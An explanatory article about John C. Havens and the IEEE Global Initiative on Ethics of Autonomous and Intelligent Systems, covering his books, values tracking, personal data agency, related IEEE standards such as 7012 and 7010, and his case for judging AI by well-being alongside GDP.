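# John C. Havens and the IEEE Global Initiative: writings and views

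## Who is John C. Havens, and what is the IEEE Global Initiative?

John C. Havens is an American writer and former public relations executive. As its first executive director, he ran the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in its early years. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a worldwide professional association, and its Standards Association (IEEE SA) publishes technical standards. The initiative is a volunteer programme under IEEE SA. Its main publication is *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD), a long set of principles and recommendations that went through two public drafts before a First Edition in 2019. EAD mostly avoids the term "AI" as vague and uses "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS) instead.

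Havens has also written books and many articles for general readers. He argues in them that people must know their own values before machines can serve them, and that individuals should set the terms on which others use their data. He wants society to judge AI by human and ecological well-being as well as by money.

### Happiness as data

Havens came to AI from outside engineering. According to his Penguin Random House author page, *John Havens*, he acted professionally in New York for more than fifteen years and advised companies such as Gillette, HP and Merck on technology and social media. He was executive vice president for social media at the PR firm Porter Novelli. In July 2012, *John Havens on the Happiness Economy* (Yohn, 2012) introduced him as an executive at the media agency Yoxi.tv, a regular contributor to the technology news site Mashable and co-author of *Tactical Transparency*,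 a business book on social media.

By then Havens had changed his subject for personal reasons. He was leaving corporate PR and grieving for his father when he began asking how to measure a life, according to Messiah University's alumni profile, *Hacking H(app)iness*. One early result was a Mashable article, "The Value of a Happiness Economy". According to Business Insider's *Hacking Happiness*, he argued there that happiness has much more to do with helping others than with annual income.

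The article led to a nonprofit, the H(app)athon Project, which Havens launched in December 2012. He explained the plan in a 2013 interview with Sustainable Brands, *John Havens Crowdsourcing Happiness To Save the World*. A person answers a survey about what gives their life meaning. Phone sensors and other tools track what the person does and keep the record in a private data store. The project uses the survey and the record to draw up a "Personal Happiness Indicator", which is a description of the person's strengths rather than a number. It then matches the person with an organisation that suits those strengths and could use a volunteer, on the theory that action and altruism make people happier.

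Havens also meant the project to inform governments. It would pool many users' answers into a live picture of well-being that policymakers could set beside gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a period. Business Insider reports that the project called this a "global mood ring". Knies, in *H(app)athon Project*, described a committee of 29 experts who were to set the parameters for a two-month experiment with volunteers around the world. The H(app)athon Project (2012) listed among the members Laura Musikanski, co-founder of The Happiness Initiative, who later worked with Havens at IEEE.

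Much of this was still a plan in mid-2013. The survey was running online and on iPhones, and the city of Somerville, Massachusetts, had agreed to a ten-month pilot, but Havens was looking for money to build the sensor part. Without that part, the project could not compare what people said they valued with how they behaved, and this comparison was its most original feature.

The book *Hacking H(app)iness* followed in March 2014. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Hacking Happiness* (2014), Havens rejects the idea that wearable devices and augmented reality must lead to surveillance. He argues that if people own their data, the same technology can help them understand themselves and connect with others. In the interview a year earlier, he had described a business model in which people would keep their information in "data vaults" and brands would deal with them openly and pay for what they used.

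In one of the book's fictional scenarios, retold in Sustainable Brands' *Can Taking Control of Our Personal Data Change the World?*, a nightclub bouncer scans the face of each person in the queue, and a phone displays the causes they support and what they have done for other people. Those without the right credentials stay outside. Many readers will find this more alarming than appealing. It also shows a problem with the whole programme, because once a record of someone's good deeds exists, other people can demand to see it, whoever owns it.

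Kirkus Reviews (2014) thought the book opened an important conversation but called the assumption that people will profit from their data, or even control its use, "a rose-colored view". Penguin Random House's page for the book quotes the review but omits this criticism. The objection is about power, since people can only set terms that companies have some reason to accept. It doesn't apply to the case for measuring well-being.

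### Looking for a code of ethics

Havens started interviewing people about AI for Mashable in 2012 and 2013. *Fear and Loathing in Robotistan* (August 2013), a post on the science blog Synthetic Daisies, was a reply to one of the resulting pieces. The blogger summarized Havens as arguing that we should fear the future of AI, if only because machines get things wrong and people trust their output too much, but thought such "robo-angst" was mostly a general fear of the unknown.

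Havens later described the fear differently. In the podcast interview *Metrics for wellbeing with John C. Havens* (Byford and Havens, 2019), he said he had worried that people would lose their humanity by handing over decisions without noticing, and never about killer robots. As neither an engineer nor an ethicist, he had assumed someone would point him to an established code of ethics for AI, but almost everyone pointed him to Isaac Asimov.

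Asimov's three laws of robotics come from science fiction stories of the 1940s. Under them, a robot must not harm a human, must obey human orders unless obeying would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two duties. The stories are largely about how these rules go wrong, and an engineer building a system to score loan applications would learn nothing from them about bias, personal data or who is responsible for mistakes. Havens was recalling events from some six years earlier. Engineering bodies, including IEEE, did have general codes of conduct, but he could not find one written for AI. The articles grew into his book *Heartificial Intelligence*, published in February 2016, and by then the work at IEEE had begun.

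### What a standard is, and where the initiative fits

When IEEE published the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, it had more than 420,000 members in over 160 countries, and IEEE SA had more than 1,900 active standards. The one most people use is IEEE 802.11, better known as Wi-Fi. A standard sets out specifications or good practice so that devices from different makers work together, or so that a customer can check whether a maker followed a known procedure. Working groups write IEEE's standards by consensus, in a process open to outsiders. The standards are voluntary, though a law or a contract can require a company to follow one.

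IEEE launched the initiative in April 2016 as the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems. It was part of Industry Connections, a programme in which groups work out ideas that may later become standards. EAD is therefore a set of recommendations, not a standard. Informal work had started in late 2015, according to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Newman, 2017), a slide deck by an IEEE SA senior director. That fits with Havens's statement that he had led the initiative since 2015.

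Raja Chatila, a professor at Sorbonne University in Paris, chaired the initiative. Kay Firth-Butterfield was vice chair and Havens executive director, and by 2019 fourteen other people sat with them on the executive committee. Thirteen volunteer committees each covered a subject, such as law, affective computing (systems that detect or simulate emotion) or autonomous weapons. Havens co-chaired two committees, on the two subjects of *Hacking H(app)iness*. He chaired Personal Data and Individual Agency with Katryna Dow, founder of the data company Meeco, and Well-being with Musikanski from the H(app)athon committee.

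The text grew quickly from one version to the next, going by the figures that IEEE gave in its account of the initiative and in the First Edition:

| Version | Date | Contributors | Contents | Public feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | December 2016 | over 100 | 8 sections, over 80 issues and candidate recommendations | over 200 pages |
| Version 2 | December 2017 | over 250 | 13 sections, over 120 issues and candidate recommendations | over 300 pages |
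| First Edition | 2019 | "more than a thousand experts" | 10 subject chapters and an introductory one | drew on comments on both drafts |

The last contributor figure is uncertain. A 2022 biography of Havens says "more than seven hundred" people created EAD, while The Institute, IEEE's magazine for members, wrote in 2019 that thousands of experts gave feedback. These totals presumably count different groups, such as drafters, committee members and people who sent in comments.

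Both drafts of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* were requests for comment. Version 1 gave the public until 6 March 2017 to respond and promised to publish the responses. The First Edition, which IEEE scheduled for launch on 10 April 2019, was the first version to drop the word "candidate" from its recommendations. The committees on autonomous weapons, extended reality, and the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence did not finish their chapters in time. The First Edition therefore has no chapter on the risks that much of the AI safety field studies.

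### What an executive director could decide

Winfield (2016), a roboticist who co-chaired the General Principles committee, thought the initiative would not have gone from nothing to a first publication without Havens's "extraordinary energy and enthusiasm". Winfield recalled a very demanding timetable and meetings held mostly by phone.

The committees drafted the chapters by consensus, with strategic guidance from a seventeen-member executive committee that included Havens. IEEE then reviewed the First Edition for consistency with its own policy statements, and for neutrality in areas where it might later want to act. The Board of Governors of IEEE SA endorsed the document and offered it to governments and businesses "for consideration". By this account, Havens could recruit people, set the pace and, as a co-chair, help write and edit two of the ten subject chapters, but he could not adopt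 a principle alone or commit IEEE to a position.

The same holds for standards. Members of the initiative could recommend a project to IEEE. If IEEE approved it, a separate working group drafted the standard with the backing of one of IEEE's technical societies. By 2019 this route and others had produced fourteen approved projects, numbered P7000 to P7013 (the P marks a project that is not yet a finished standard). The First Edition names an EAD committee as the inspiration for eight of them, and five of those eight came from the two committees that Havens co-chaired:

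- P7002, on data privacy
- P7004, on children's and students' data
- P7005, on employees' data
- P7006, on software agents that manage a person's data
- P7010, on well-being metrics, which became the standard IEEE 7010 in 2020

This is a better sign of where Havens's interests had an influence than any job title, though a committee's other chairs and many members also shape its work.

It is less clear who first had the idea. The speaker biographies for ITU's *IEEE Knowledge Cafe* (2022), a session that Havens moderated at a United Nations forum, credit him with the "initial ideation, framing and execution" of bringing EAD's contributors together, and name him as founding chair of IEEE 7000 and IEEE 7010. EAD's acknowledgements credit Eileen Lach, IEEE's former general counsel, as "catalyst" for the initiative's development within IEEE, and thank Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director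 of IEEE SA, for his leadership and constant support. Both accounts may be right, since an outsider with a proposal would have needed allies inside a large institution.

Havens is careful to separate his opinions from his job. Early in the 2019 podcast he said that he was "speaking as John" and that IEEE's board had not approved everything he would say, and he repeated this before discussing capitalism and socialism. EAD has a similar disclaimer that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily IEEE's. His talks and books are therefore good evidence of his own views but weak evidence of what IEEE does.

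### The Council on Extended Intelligence

In June 2018 Havens took on a second directorship, at the Council on Extended Intelligence. *Embracing a Future with Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Ito, 2018) describes how Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, met Havens at an Aspen Institute roundtable on AI and soon drafted the beginnings of the council with him. "Extended intelligence" is the idea that intelligence arises in networks of people and machines rather than inside any single brain or program. IEEE and the MIT Media Lab launched the council with about fifty members, including legal scholars, members of parliaments and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. Its three projects were to teach the idea of extended intelligence, write a data policy template to help people reclaim their digital identity, and write a template of well-being indicators for governments. The work on data and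 well-being returned to the two themes of the H(app)athon Project.

The council published one report, *The Case for Extended Intelligence*, and invited comments on it. It appears to have lapsed after that. In November 2025, the responses were still listed on the council's website, *A Vision for Responsible Participant Design*, as due to be featured in work "later in 2019". Havens's biographies from 2022 onwards don't mention the council.

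### Dates of office

Havens most likely stopped being executive director of the initiative in the winter of 2021–22, though the sources disagree about the date. IDSC's *Guest Speaker John C. Havens* (2021), for a university talk on 3 December 2021, still gave him that title. By 31 March 2022, a podcast listing, AI To Uplift Humanity's *John C. Havens, Sustainability Practice Lead at IEEE Standards Association* (2022), gave only his new post, and in June the United Nations forum biography described him as "previously" executive director.

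In April 2024, Stanford HAI's page *John C. Havens* still gave his old title alongside his newer sustainability roles. Because it includes those roles, the page is not simply an old biography, and Havens may have kept using the title for a while. But the forum biography is better evidence because it is explicit and comes from an event in which he took part.

Havens's current IEEE title doesn't establish the date of the change either. In August 2026 the IEEE Standards Association's staff profile, *John C. Havens*, listed him as director of emerging technologies and strategic development, and as "Founding Executive Director" of the initiative. Voices of VR, a podcast on virtual reality, had introduced him with nearly the same director's title in June 2020, so he held both posts for a time. The initiative continued after the change, and in 2023 its executive committee agreed on a renewed version,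 the Global Initiative 2.0.

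## How are machines to learn what people value?

The argument of *Heartificial Intelligence* starts from a question that Havens kept using in talks: "How will machines know what we value if we don't know ourselves?" He called it the book's central question in a 2015 interview that Beard published as *Author and Hieroglyph Community Member John C. Havens*.

Phones, websites and sensors already record what people do, and companies infer what they want from these records. Havens objects that the records show only outward behaviour. Nobody asks people what their behaviour meant, so algorithms end up assigning values to them. He fears that people will eventually have no preferences left that they formed themselves. He wants people to work out what they value, put it into a form that machines can read, and decide who may read it.

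Havens told The Huffington Post that people had five or perhaps ten years to state their values before the organisations tracking them made the decisions instead. Even the longer period, counted from the book's publication in February 2016, is now over.

Each chapter of the book opens with a fictional scene. In the first, a doctor tells a version of Havens that his daughter will die unless she accepts technology into her body. In the third, his grown son sends an android with a copy of his mind instead of visiting. Havens said in Byford and Havens that he wrote the scenes to find out how he would deal with such choices. His father died of Parkinson's disease in 2011, and Havens would gladly have seen him fitted with a brain implant if it had given them a couple more years together.

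Reviewers seem to have liked this approach, though most of the evidence comes from Penguin Random House's *Praise for Heartificial Intelligence*, a page of quotations that the publisher chose. Kirkus called the book "an astute philosophical meditation". ZDNet's reviewer thought Havens wanted to provoke readers into finding their own answers more than to argue a case at length. The page needs some care because the publisher took its first quotation from the introduction to the Huffington Post interview, rearranged the sentences and cut the words "a new book argues".

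The first step of the argument is open to doubt. People act on values they can't put into words, so a machine that learned from their actions might not need them to know what they value. A lot therefore depends on how much people's behaviour reveals about their values, which is the subject of the book's scene about a kitchen robot.

### The robot and the cat

The scene, which Havens released as *Excerpt, Heartificial Intelligence*, is set in 2037. Havens's son Richard works for Moralign, a company that programs human values into other firms' machines and tests the machines before they go on sale. The company is testing Spat, a five-foot robot that cooks for older people at home. Spat has chosen to make a chicken curry because it detected chicken in the freezer. One of Richard's colleagues then takes away the chicken, all the other meat and the tofu. A robotic cat moves around the kitchen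 to get Spat used to pets.

Spat opens a tin of cat food made largely from chicken, and Richard worries that the cat food will go into the curry. Spat gives it to the cat. When the timer rings for the chicken, Spat puts the cat in the hot pan because it had classed the device as a real cat, and therefore as meat.

Richard explains that Spat's operating system uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each situation, and the machine learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward. In the inverse method, the machine observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice.

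Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive because nobody has to write the values down. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, gives the example of a self-driving car. A programmer who wrote the reward function by hand would have to list everything a good driver does and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. With the inverse method, a program estimates those weights from records of people driving.

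The trouble is that the same behaviour fits many reward functions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this degeneracy and treat it as a key issue for every version of the method. The mathematics shows how bad it can get. Suppose an agent takes the same action in every state. That behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every alternative action,

(P₁ − P₂)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

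Here R lists the reward in each state. P₁ contains the chances of moving from one state to another under the observed action, and P₂ contains those chances under the alternative. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state for an agent that always takes the observed action. The inequality therefore means that switching once to the alternative never leads, on average, to a better position.

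If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds, whatever the agent did. A reward of five everywhere also satisfies the condition, because no state is then better than any other. Even if a machine watched a cook for a year, its observations would be consistent with the cook wanting nothing.

Ng and Russell address this ambiguity by adding criteria for choosing among the reward functions that fit. They look for one that makes the observed action better than the next best action by as much as possible, and they favour functions that give small rewards in few states. Linear programming, a standard technique, can find such a function efficiently, but it isn't guaranteed to be the one the person had in mind.

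In Havens's scene, Richard says that degeneracy "aids our testing" and helps Moralign refine a robot until its behaviour matches a value that people recognise. That gets the paper backwards, since Ng and Russell treated degeneracy as a difficulty and designed their heuristics to remove it.

The story is better than Richard's explanation of it. A cook who wants meat in the pan on time and a cook who wants the same but would never harm a pet do exactly the same things while there is chicken in the fridge. A robot that had watched either of them couldn't tell which kind of cook it was watching until the chicken ran out.

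Richard is partly right, because unusual situations can separate reward functions that ordinary ones can't. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a version of this for agents whose choices include some randomness. They showed that observing such an agent pursue the same goals in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. But this requires watching people in those environments. Moralign watched the robot instead, which reveals the robot's mistake but not the right answer.

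The choice of features causes a separate difficulty. In large problems, as The Gradient explains, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the programmer picks, such as a car's average speed. If nobody includes a feature for "this is someone's pet", the machine can't learn a weight for it, however much it observes. Havens told Beard that a robot has to learn "explicitly" not to cook the cat. He was right, but explicit teaching gives up much of what made learning by observation attractive.

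Developers of language models now mostly use another method. They describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, then train it on people's or other models' judgements of which answers are better. This makes Richard's complaint that someone would have to translate written values into code out of date, although the values are mostly those of the developer and the raters, not those of the person using the model.

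Another limit of inverse reinforcement learning supports Havens's case more than degeneracy does. The basic method assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, and Ng and Russell listed the mistakes of real agents as a problem for later research. If someone loves the outdoors but spends every day at a desk, the method will infer that they prefer being at a desk.

### Values tracking

Havens's answer is to ask people. In 2018, in a keynote at a conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Havens went through the exercise that his H(app)athon Project had used, a version of which appears near the end of *Heartificial Intelligence*:

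1. A person rates twelve values, such as family, nature and spirituality, from 1 to 10 for how much they matter in that person's life.
2. At the end of each day for three weeks, an email asks how far the person lived by each value that day. For nature, a day outdoors scores 10 and a day indoors scores zero.
3. The project averages the 21 daily scores for each value and compares the average with the first rating.

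In Havens's example, someone rates nature 9 for importance but then averages 3 for living by that value. Havens means the gap of 6 as a prompt for reflection, not a verdict. The person might be happier spending more time outdoors, or nature might matter less to them than they thought. He compared this with money, telling the economists that most people know roughly what is in their bank account but not how much time they spent with their family.

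The comparison makes sense, but the average is easy to misread. Someone who spends every Saturday and Sunday outdoors and every weekday inside would score 10 on six of the 21 days and zero on the others. That averages 2.9, almost exactly the 3 in Havens's example, yet few people would say this person neglects nature. Havens admitted, in effect, that the project wasn't working very hard on the empirical side, and the results he reported were remarks from participants. Some said nobody had ever told them they could track their values, and that they saw their priorities only after rating all twelve values together.

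Havens gave two accounts of where the twelve values came from. He told Beard that he and a friend with a PhD in positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, had reviewed earlier studies and found twelve values common to men and women across many cultures. In Atlanta he credited the terms to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The twelve differ from the ten basic values in Schwartz's 1992 theory, which are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

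Both accounts could be partly true, if the review drew on Schwartz's work. But Schwartz's values are broad motives, while family, art and education are areas of life, so evidence that people in many countries recognise his ten values doesn't carry over to the list of twelve. This matters little for a self-help exercise, in which any reasonable list will start people thinking, but it would matter a good deal if machines used the list as a common format for human values.

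Havens also says that people's well-being falls if they don't live by their values. He made the claim to Beard, to the Huffington Post and in Atlanta, each time citing research but no particular study. The claim is plausible, but the exercise he describes can't test it, because the daily email asks about values and not about how the person's life is going. Even if people with large gaps between their values and their actions were unhappier, the unhappiness could be causing the gaps, since depression keeps people indoors and away from their friends.

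Havens recommends that engineers ask about values differently, using value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman developed in the 1990s. The designers of a phone, for example, find out what its future users care about, then list what would violate those values. If users worry about surveillance, the designers add a setting to limit it. Havens's friend Edson, a roboticist from Brazil, gave him an example of what happens when designers don't do this. An American team may build a home robot that looks people in the eye, which can unsettle users in Japan or China, where a lowered gaze often shows respect. The method works with groups of users before a product exists, so it can't identify what one particular person wants, and a machine would need that person's own record to learn it.

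### What is ours to reveal?

Because a record of someone's values is among the most sensitive kinds of personal data, Havens's case for values tracking depends on data agency, a person's ability to see their own data and set the terms on which others use it. He dislikes the question "what do you have to hide?" and proposes asking "what is ours to reveal?" instead.

His main example is software that supposedly tells from a photograph whether someone is gay. He asked the parents in his Atlanta audience how they would feel if classmates treated their child as gay because an algorithm had classified the child that way, before the child had told anyone. In Byford and Havens he added the case of a Catholic who converts to Judaism. A friend would ask what led to the decision, but a system trained on years of purchases would go on treating the person as Catholic. If people believe that an app is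 99 per cent accurate, they may conclude that anyone who disputes its results is lying.

The technical part of his proposal is a personal cloud. Havens told Beard that a person's data now sits in two or three hundred places. A personal cloud would bring it together behind a dashboard where the person chooses who can see what, and when. The person would also set their own terms and conditions, which Havens imagines as about ten drop-down menus, perhaps with strict settings for medical data and looser ones for shopping. On entering a website or a virtual world, the person would accept its terms and present their own.

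He contrasts this with the usual click-through contract, which people must accept in full or go without the service. People in London once agreed to terms for free Wi-Fi that required them to give up their first-born child.

These tools would do less about the photograph than Havens suggests. Personal terms bind a company that agrees to them, but not a stranger with a camera and an app who hasn't. Only a law against that use would help.

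With values and permissions in place, machines could act for people. Havens takes the term "moral proxy" from the engineer and philosopher Jason Millar. A medical proxy makes treatment decisions according to a patient's ethical preferences. Similarly, a self-driving car could read its passenger's values and follow them within local law. Havens told Beard that such a car might let an Orthodox Jewish family use the fast lane to get home before the Sabbath.

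The example is awkward. The family would have to disclose its religion to use the road, which is the kind of disclosure Havens wants people to control. Other drivers would have to make way, and they may have urgent values too. A machine that knew everyone's values perfectly would still need a rule for deciding between them.

Havens raised a related question when he commented on the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 that came out of a Future of Life Institute conference in 2017. Under one of them, developers should build superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals". In *John C. Havens Interview* (Conn, 2017), he asked whose ideals these were, and suggested human rights as a firmer basis because people can point to actual United Nations rules. This is a sensible answer, but it differs from values tracking because human rights set limits that hold for everyone,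 whatever their scores for family or nature.

He also wanted the principles to define safety more broadly. Between two self-driving cars equally good at avoiding pedestrians, he would choose the one that provably didn't harvest his facial and eye-tracking data. His favourite words in the safety principle were "and verifiably so", since people who disagree about what is safe can still check what a maker has done. He wanted to drop the qualifier "where applicable and feasible" because any company could use it to avoid complying. He thought the responsibility principle should name companies as well as designers and builders, because an engineer with moral doubts about a project can often only quit or blow the whistle.

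### Would companies accept people's terms?

The obvious objection to personal terms is that large companies will ignore them. Havens has heard this for years and has two replies. The first is that it's no more a reason to give up than the extent of human trafficking is a reason to give up on human rights. This is a fair moral point, but it doesn't show that companies will honor the terms, since human rights have force where courts and governments uphold them.

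His second reply is commercial. Dozens of companies can buy the same tracking data about a person, so none gains much advantage from it. A razor company that accepted a customer's terms could learn directly what the customer wanted and spend less on advertising. This may well appeal to companies that buy advertising, but it won't to those that sell it. Havens himself makes an exception for the sellers, whom he calls "the people controlling the pipes". In 2015 he told Beard that personal clouds weren't in the interest of Facebook or Google, which make money from the data.

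A member of the Atlanta audience asked how people could control their data when they could hardly get a phone number delisted. Havens pointed to Estonia, where he said citizens own their data and a doctor who wants to see it must ask them by phone or text. He granted that a small country isn't a perfect model for the United States. Because the Estonian state sets the rules, the example supports legislation more than it supports voluntary terms.

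### Data agency in IEEE's work

Data agency entered IEEE's work through the chapter on personal data and individual agency in *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD), which Havens edited with Katryna Dow. He told Byford that he was very proud of it and gave Dow most of the credit. He thinks privacy law is incomplete without data agency, because under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) people trust governments and companies to protect their data but have no tool for speaking for themselves. Like the rest of EAD, the chapter is still only guidance in 2026.

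Two standards projects tried to build the tool. Havens was closest to P7006, on personal data agents. He submitted the request in February 2017, according to IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), and Dow chaired the working group. The project was to describe a personal AI whose "inputs, learning, ethics, rules and values" the individual controls. It would act as a proxy when machines make decisions with other machines, much like Millar's moral proxy. In the podcast, Havens compared it to a lawyer who calls when something comes up. DataEthics' *IEEE New Standards Project* also mentions data vaults, which Havens had promoted since his time at the H(app)athon Project.

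The request also lists as a "key goal" teaching governments and companies why such agents are in their best interests. This is an unusual goal for a technical standard, and it suggests that the working group already expected resistance. IEEE approved the project in March 2017, and the group hoped to finish in August 2018. The project's authorisation expired at the end of 2021. IEEE's later list of AI standards and projects includes other unfinished work from the same series but not P7006, so the project most likely lapsed without producing a standard.

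According to IEEE (2026), the P7012 project on machine-readable privacy terms began in December 2017, and the finished standard, IEEE 7012-2025, was published on 20 January 2026. The standard covers dealings with websites, apps and AI agents. A neutral body that isn't a business keeps a list of standard agreements. A person, or software acting for them, points to one or more of these, and the company accepts one. Both sides sign electronically and keep matching records, which either can use in an audit or a dispute.

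This is narrower than what Havens had described. People choose from ready-made agreements, much as artists choose a Creative Commons licence. The standard doesn't include negotiation over the wording or a profile of the person's values, but it does give the person a contract, which is worth more than a signal that a company may ignore. Havens was promoting the project by 2019, but it isn't one of the five that came from his two committees. Doc Searls chaired its working group.

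The standard is voluntary, so the old objection still applies. IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* describes a new programme of training, pilots and certification to "bridge the gap" between the standard and its real-world use. The standard's supporters held a workshop at a data protection conference in May 2026, and CPDP's *IEEE 7012/ MyTerms in Practice* shows they were still looking for organisations that might deploy it. IEEE's list of who should join the new programme begins with large digital platforms, the companies Havens had thought least likely to want it.

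## Why does Havens want AI judged by well-being and not by GDP alone?

Havens's economic argument applies the idea behind values tracking to a whole country. He thinks people who never check how they spend their days lose sight of what they care about, and that a society that counts only money does too. Havens made this argument to economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's conference in 2018, and again a year later in Byford and Havens.

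Havens argues that societies pursue what they measure, and that they watch GDP most closely. GDP counts some harm as gain and leaves out much of what makes life good. AI can raise output very quickly, so if output is the only test of success, AI will serve the few people who profit from it. Companies that judge themselves by shareholder returns have a similar problem, so Havens wants them to answer for social and environmental results too. He wants to add to GDP rather than abolish it, and told the economists that he was for "GDP plus".

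### What GDP counts and what it misses

Havens's two favourite examples of what GDP counts are an oil spill and a traffic jam. When a ship hits an island and spills its oil, the cleanup workers' pay adds to GDP. Cars stuck in traffic burn more fuel, which also raises GDP. A parent who stays at home to raise a child adds nothing to GDP, and neither does a healthy coastline. In *The Five New Words*, an article for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2020), Havens linked GDP's omission of care to the attitudes towards women when GDP was being developed.

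The examples are a little too simple. A spill also closes fisheries and empties hotels, which lowers GDP, and drivers who spend more on petrol have less to spend on other things, so GDP could rise or fall. Still, GDP counts the money spent on repairing damage and doesn't subtract the damage.

Havens also recalls telling his boss at a record shop, when he was sixteen, that they had made $2,000 that week. His boss told him to subtract wages, rent and other costs, which left about $600. Havens thinks GDP often ignores costs in the same way. He is partly right, because GDP makes no deduction for worn-out machinery or for lost nature, such as the coastline. But it does subtract what businesses buy from one another, and it should include wages because they are somebody's income.

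Economists knew about these limits from the start. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely" be inferred from them, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. GDP per head also doesn't show who gets the money. Havens gave the economists a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI could make global GDP up to 14 per cent higher in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion. He paired it with a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could make inequality much worse.

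### Why would a company keep a job it can automate?

Havens told his audience that under the present rules there is "no valid business reason" not to automate every job as fast as possible. A lawyer had once asked him whether to replace ten junior associates, each paid about $50,000 a year, with software costing about $250,000, and Havens didn't know. The software would raise productivity by 70 per cent and cut errors by 85 per cent, and the saved salaries would cover its price in six months.

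Havens thinks it's unfair to tell companies to maximise returns every quarter and also to protect jobs. He described an alternative he had explored with a member of parliament at an event in the EU. A chief executive would report environmental and social figures to shareholders alongside the financial ones, and lose her job if she missed them.

The argument conflates GDP, a statistic about a country, with shareholder return, the aim of a company. Law firms don't consult GDP before dismissing junior staff, and if the United States dropped GDP tomorrow, the lawyer would face the same financial calculation. GDP could still matter indirectly, because a government that wants growth may be reluctant to tax or restrict automation. Havens's evidence for this is mostly his experience of meetings, where a long discussion ends as soon as somebody says "don't hinder innovation". That seems plausible,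 but the evidence is limited. Better national statistics and wider duties for companies are separate reforms, and only the second would affect the lawyer directly.

"No valid business reason" is also too strong. A law firm may keep junior lawyers because it will need senior ones in ten years, or because its clients want to deal with a person. But these reasons get weaker as software improves, so the worry is still reasonable.

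Havens also cites the business scholar Michael Porter, who argues that a company can profit by solving social problems, an idea he calls "shared value". In Havens's example, a company helped coffee growers in Costa Rica out of squalid conditions and its business did better. But a case like this doesn't require a new measure of success, because the right decision is also the profitable one. The triple bottom line, which judges a company by its results for people and planet as well as its profit, makes a difference only when the three conflict.

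Havens saw this by 2019. He told Byford that a triple bottom line is empty if companies still put profit first each quarter and "try to do cool things for the climate". He wanted all three parts to count equally, with figures for each, and praised B Corps, companies that he said were changing their legal structure to commit themselves to this. He didn't explain who would dismiss a chief executive who met her profit target but missed the others. In an ordinary company the board decides that, and shareholders elect the board.

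### The car park

Havens's main example of a different way to judge AI is the self-driving car. Its makers already consider safety and profit, and Havens wants them to consult well-being indicators too, such as the Happy Planet Index or the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. A city with self-driving cars might need fewer cars and car parks. It could plant trees on the empty land, and the makers could calculate the carbon saved. Havens also suggested that families might turn their seats to face each other and regain some of the time they used to share at the dinner table.

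Byford objected that somebody would build houses or shops on the land. Havens replied that if people and planet counted as much as money, a city might decide it needed the green space more, or it might build houses with solar and wind power that also supplied the neighbours. He cared that someone had considered people and planet before building.

This is a reasonable view of town planning, but it weakens much of the example. The green space was supposed to be a benefit of the car, but it depends on a planning decision that the carmaker doesn't control. Even the smaller number of cars isn't certain, since owners might send their cars home empty to avoid paying for parking. The indicators would help a city see what it was giving up, but not decide whether to prefer a park or a hundred homes.

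### The search for a better number

Havens took his alternatives to GDP from governments and economists. He greatly admires Stiglitz, who led a commission that advised governments in 2009 to shift emphasis from measuring production to measuring people's well-being. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, followed with its Better Life Index, which lets users decide how much each aspect of life should count. Havens compared the index to his own values survey. He also mentioned Bhutan's Gross National Happiness and, in 2019, New Zealand's new well-being budget, which tied spending to indicators such as caregiving, education and the environment. He said New Zealand was linking its plans for AI to that budget.

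This movement has since grown without replacing GDP. Britain now publishes 59 measures of national well-being every year and seven headline ones every quarter, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). Hoffren's *YK:n pääsihteerin tilaama raportti* (June 2026) describes the first global plan to supplement GDP, with 31 indicators proposed by a group that the UN Secretary-General appointed. The group couldn't agree on a single figure for well-being.

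Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026), in *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, think a large part of the problem with alternatives to GDP is that they lack a single figure. GDP has internationally agreed rules, and economic models and institutions depend on it. The alternatives are mostly dashboards, sets of indicators shown side by side, which overwhelm readers and let politicians pick the figures that suit them. Burger and colleagues propose using people's own rating of their lives as the main measure and keeping the other indicators to explain it.

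That would be easier to communicate, but it conflicts with Havens's argument. He objects to any single key indicator, and he insists that well-being in this sense doesn't mean mood or happiness. People could also be very satisfied with their lives while using up resources that their grandchildren will need. On the other hand, IEEE's work on well-being uses a dashboard, and a dashboard with no order of priority is easy to ignore.

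### From Brussels to IEEE 7010

The full title of the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD) includes the words "A Vision for Prioritizing Human Well-being". Under one of its general principles, creators of autonomous and intelligent systems should treat increased human well-being as a primary measure of success, and a chapter explains how they might do so. The IEEE 7010 standard sets out a procedure for applying this idea, and IEEE has promoted the standard under the heading "Beyond GDP".

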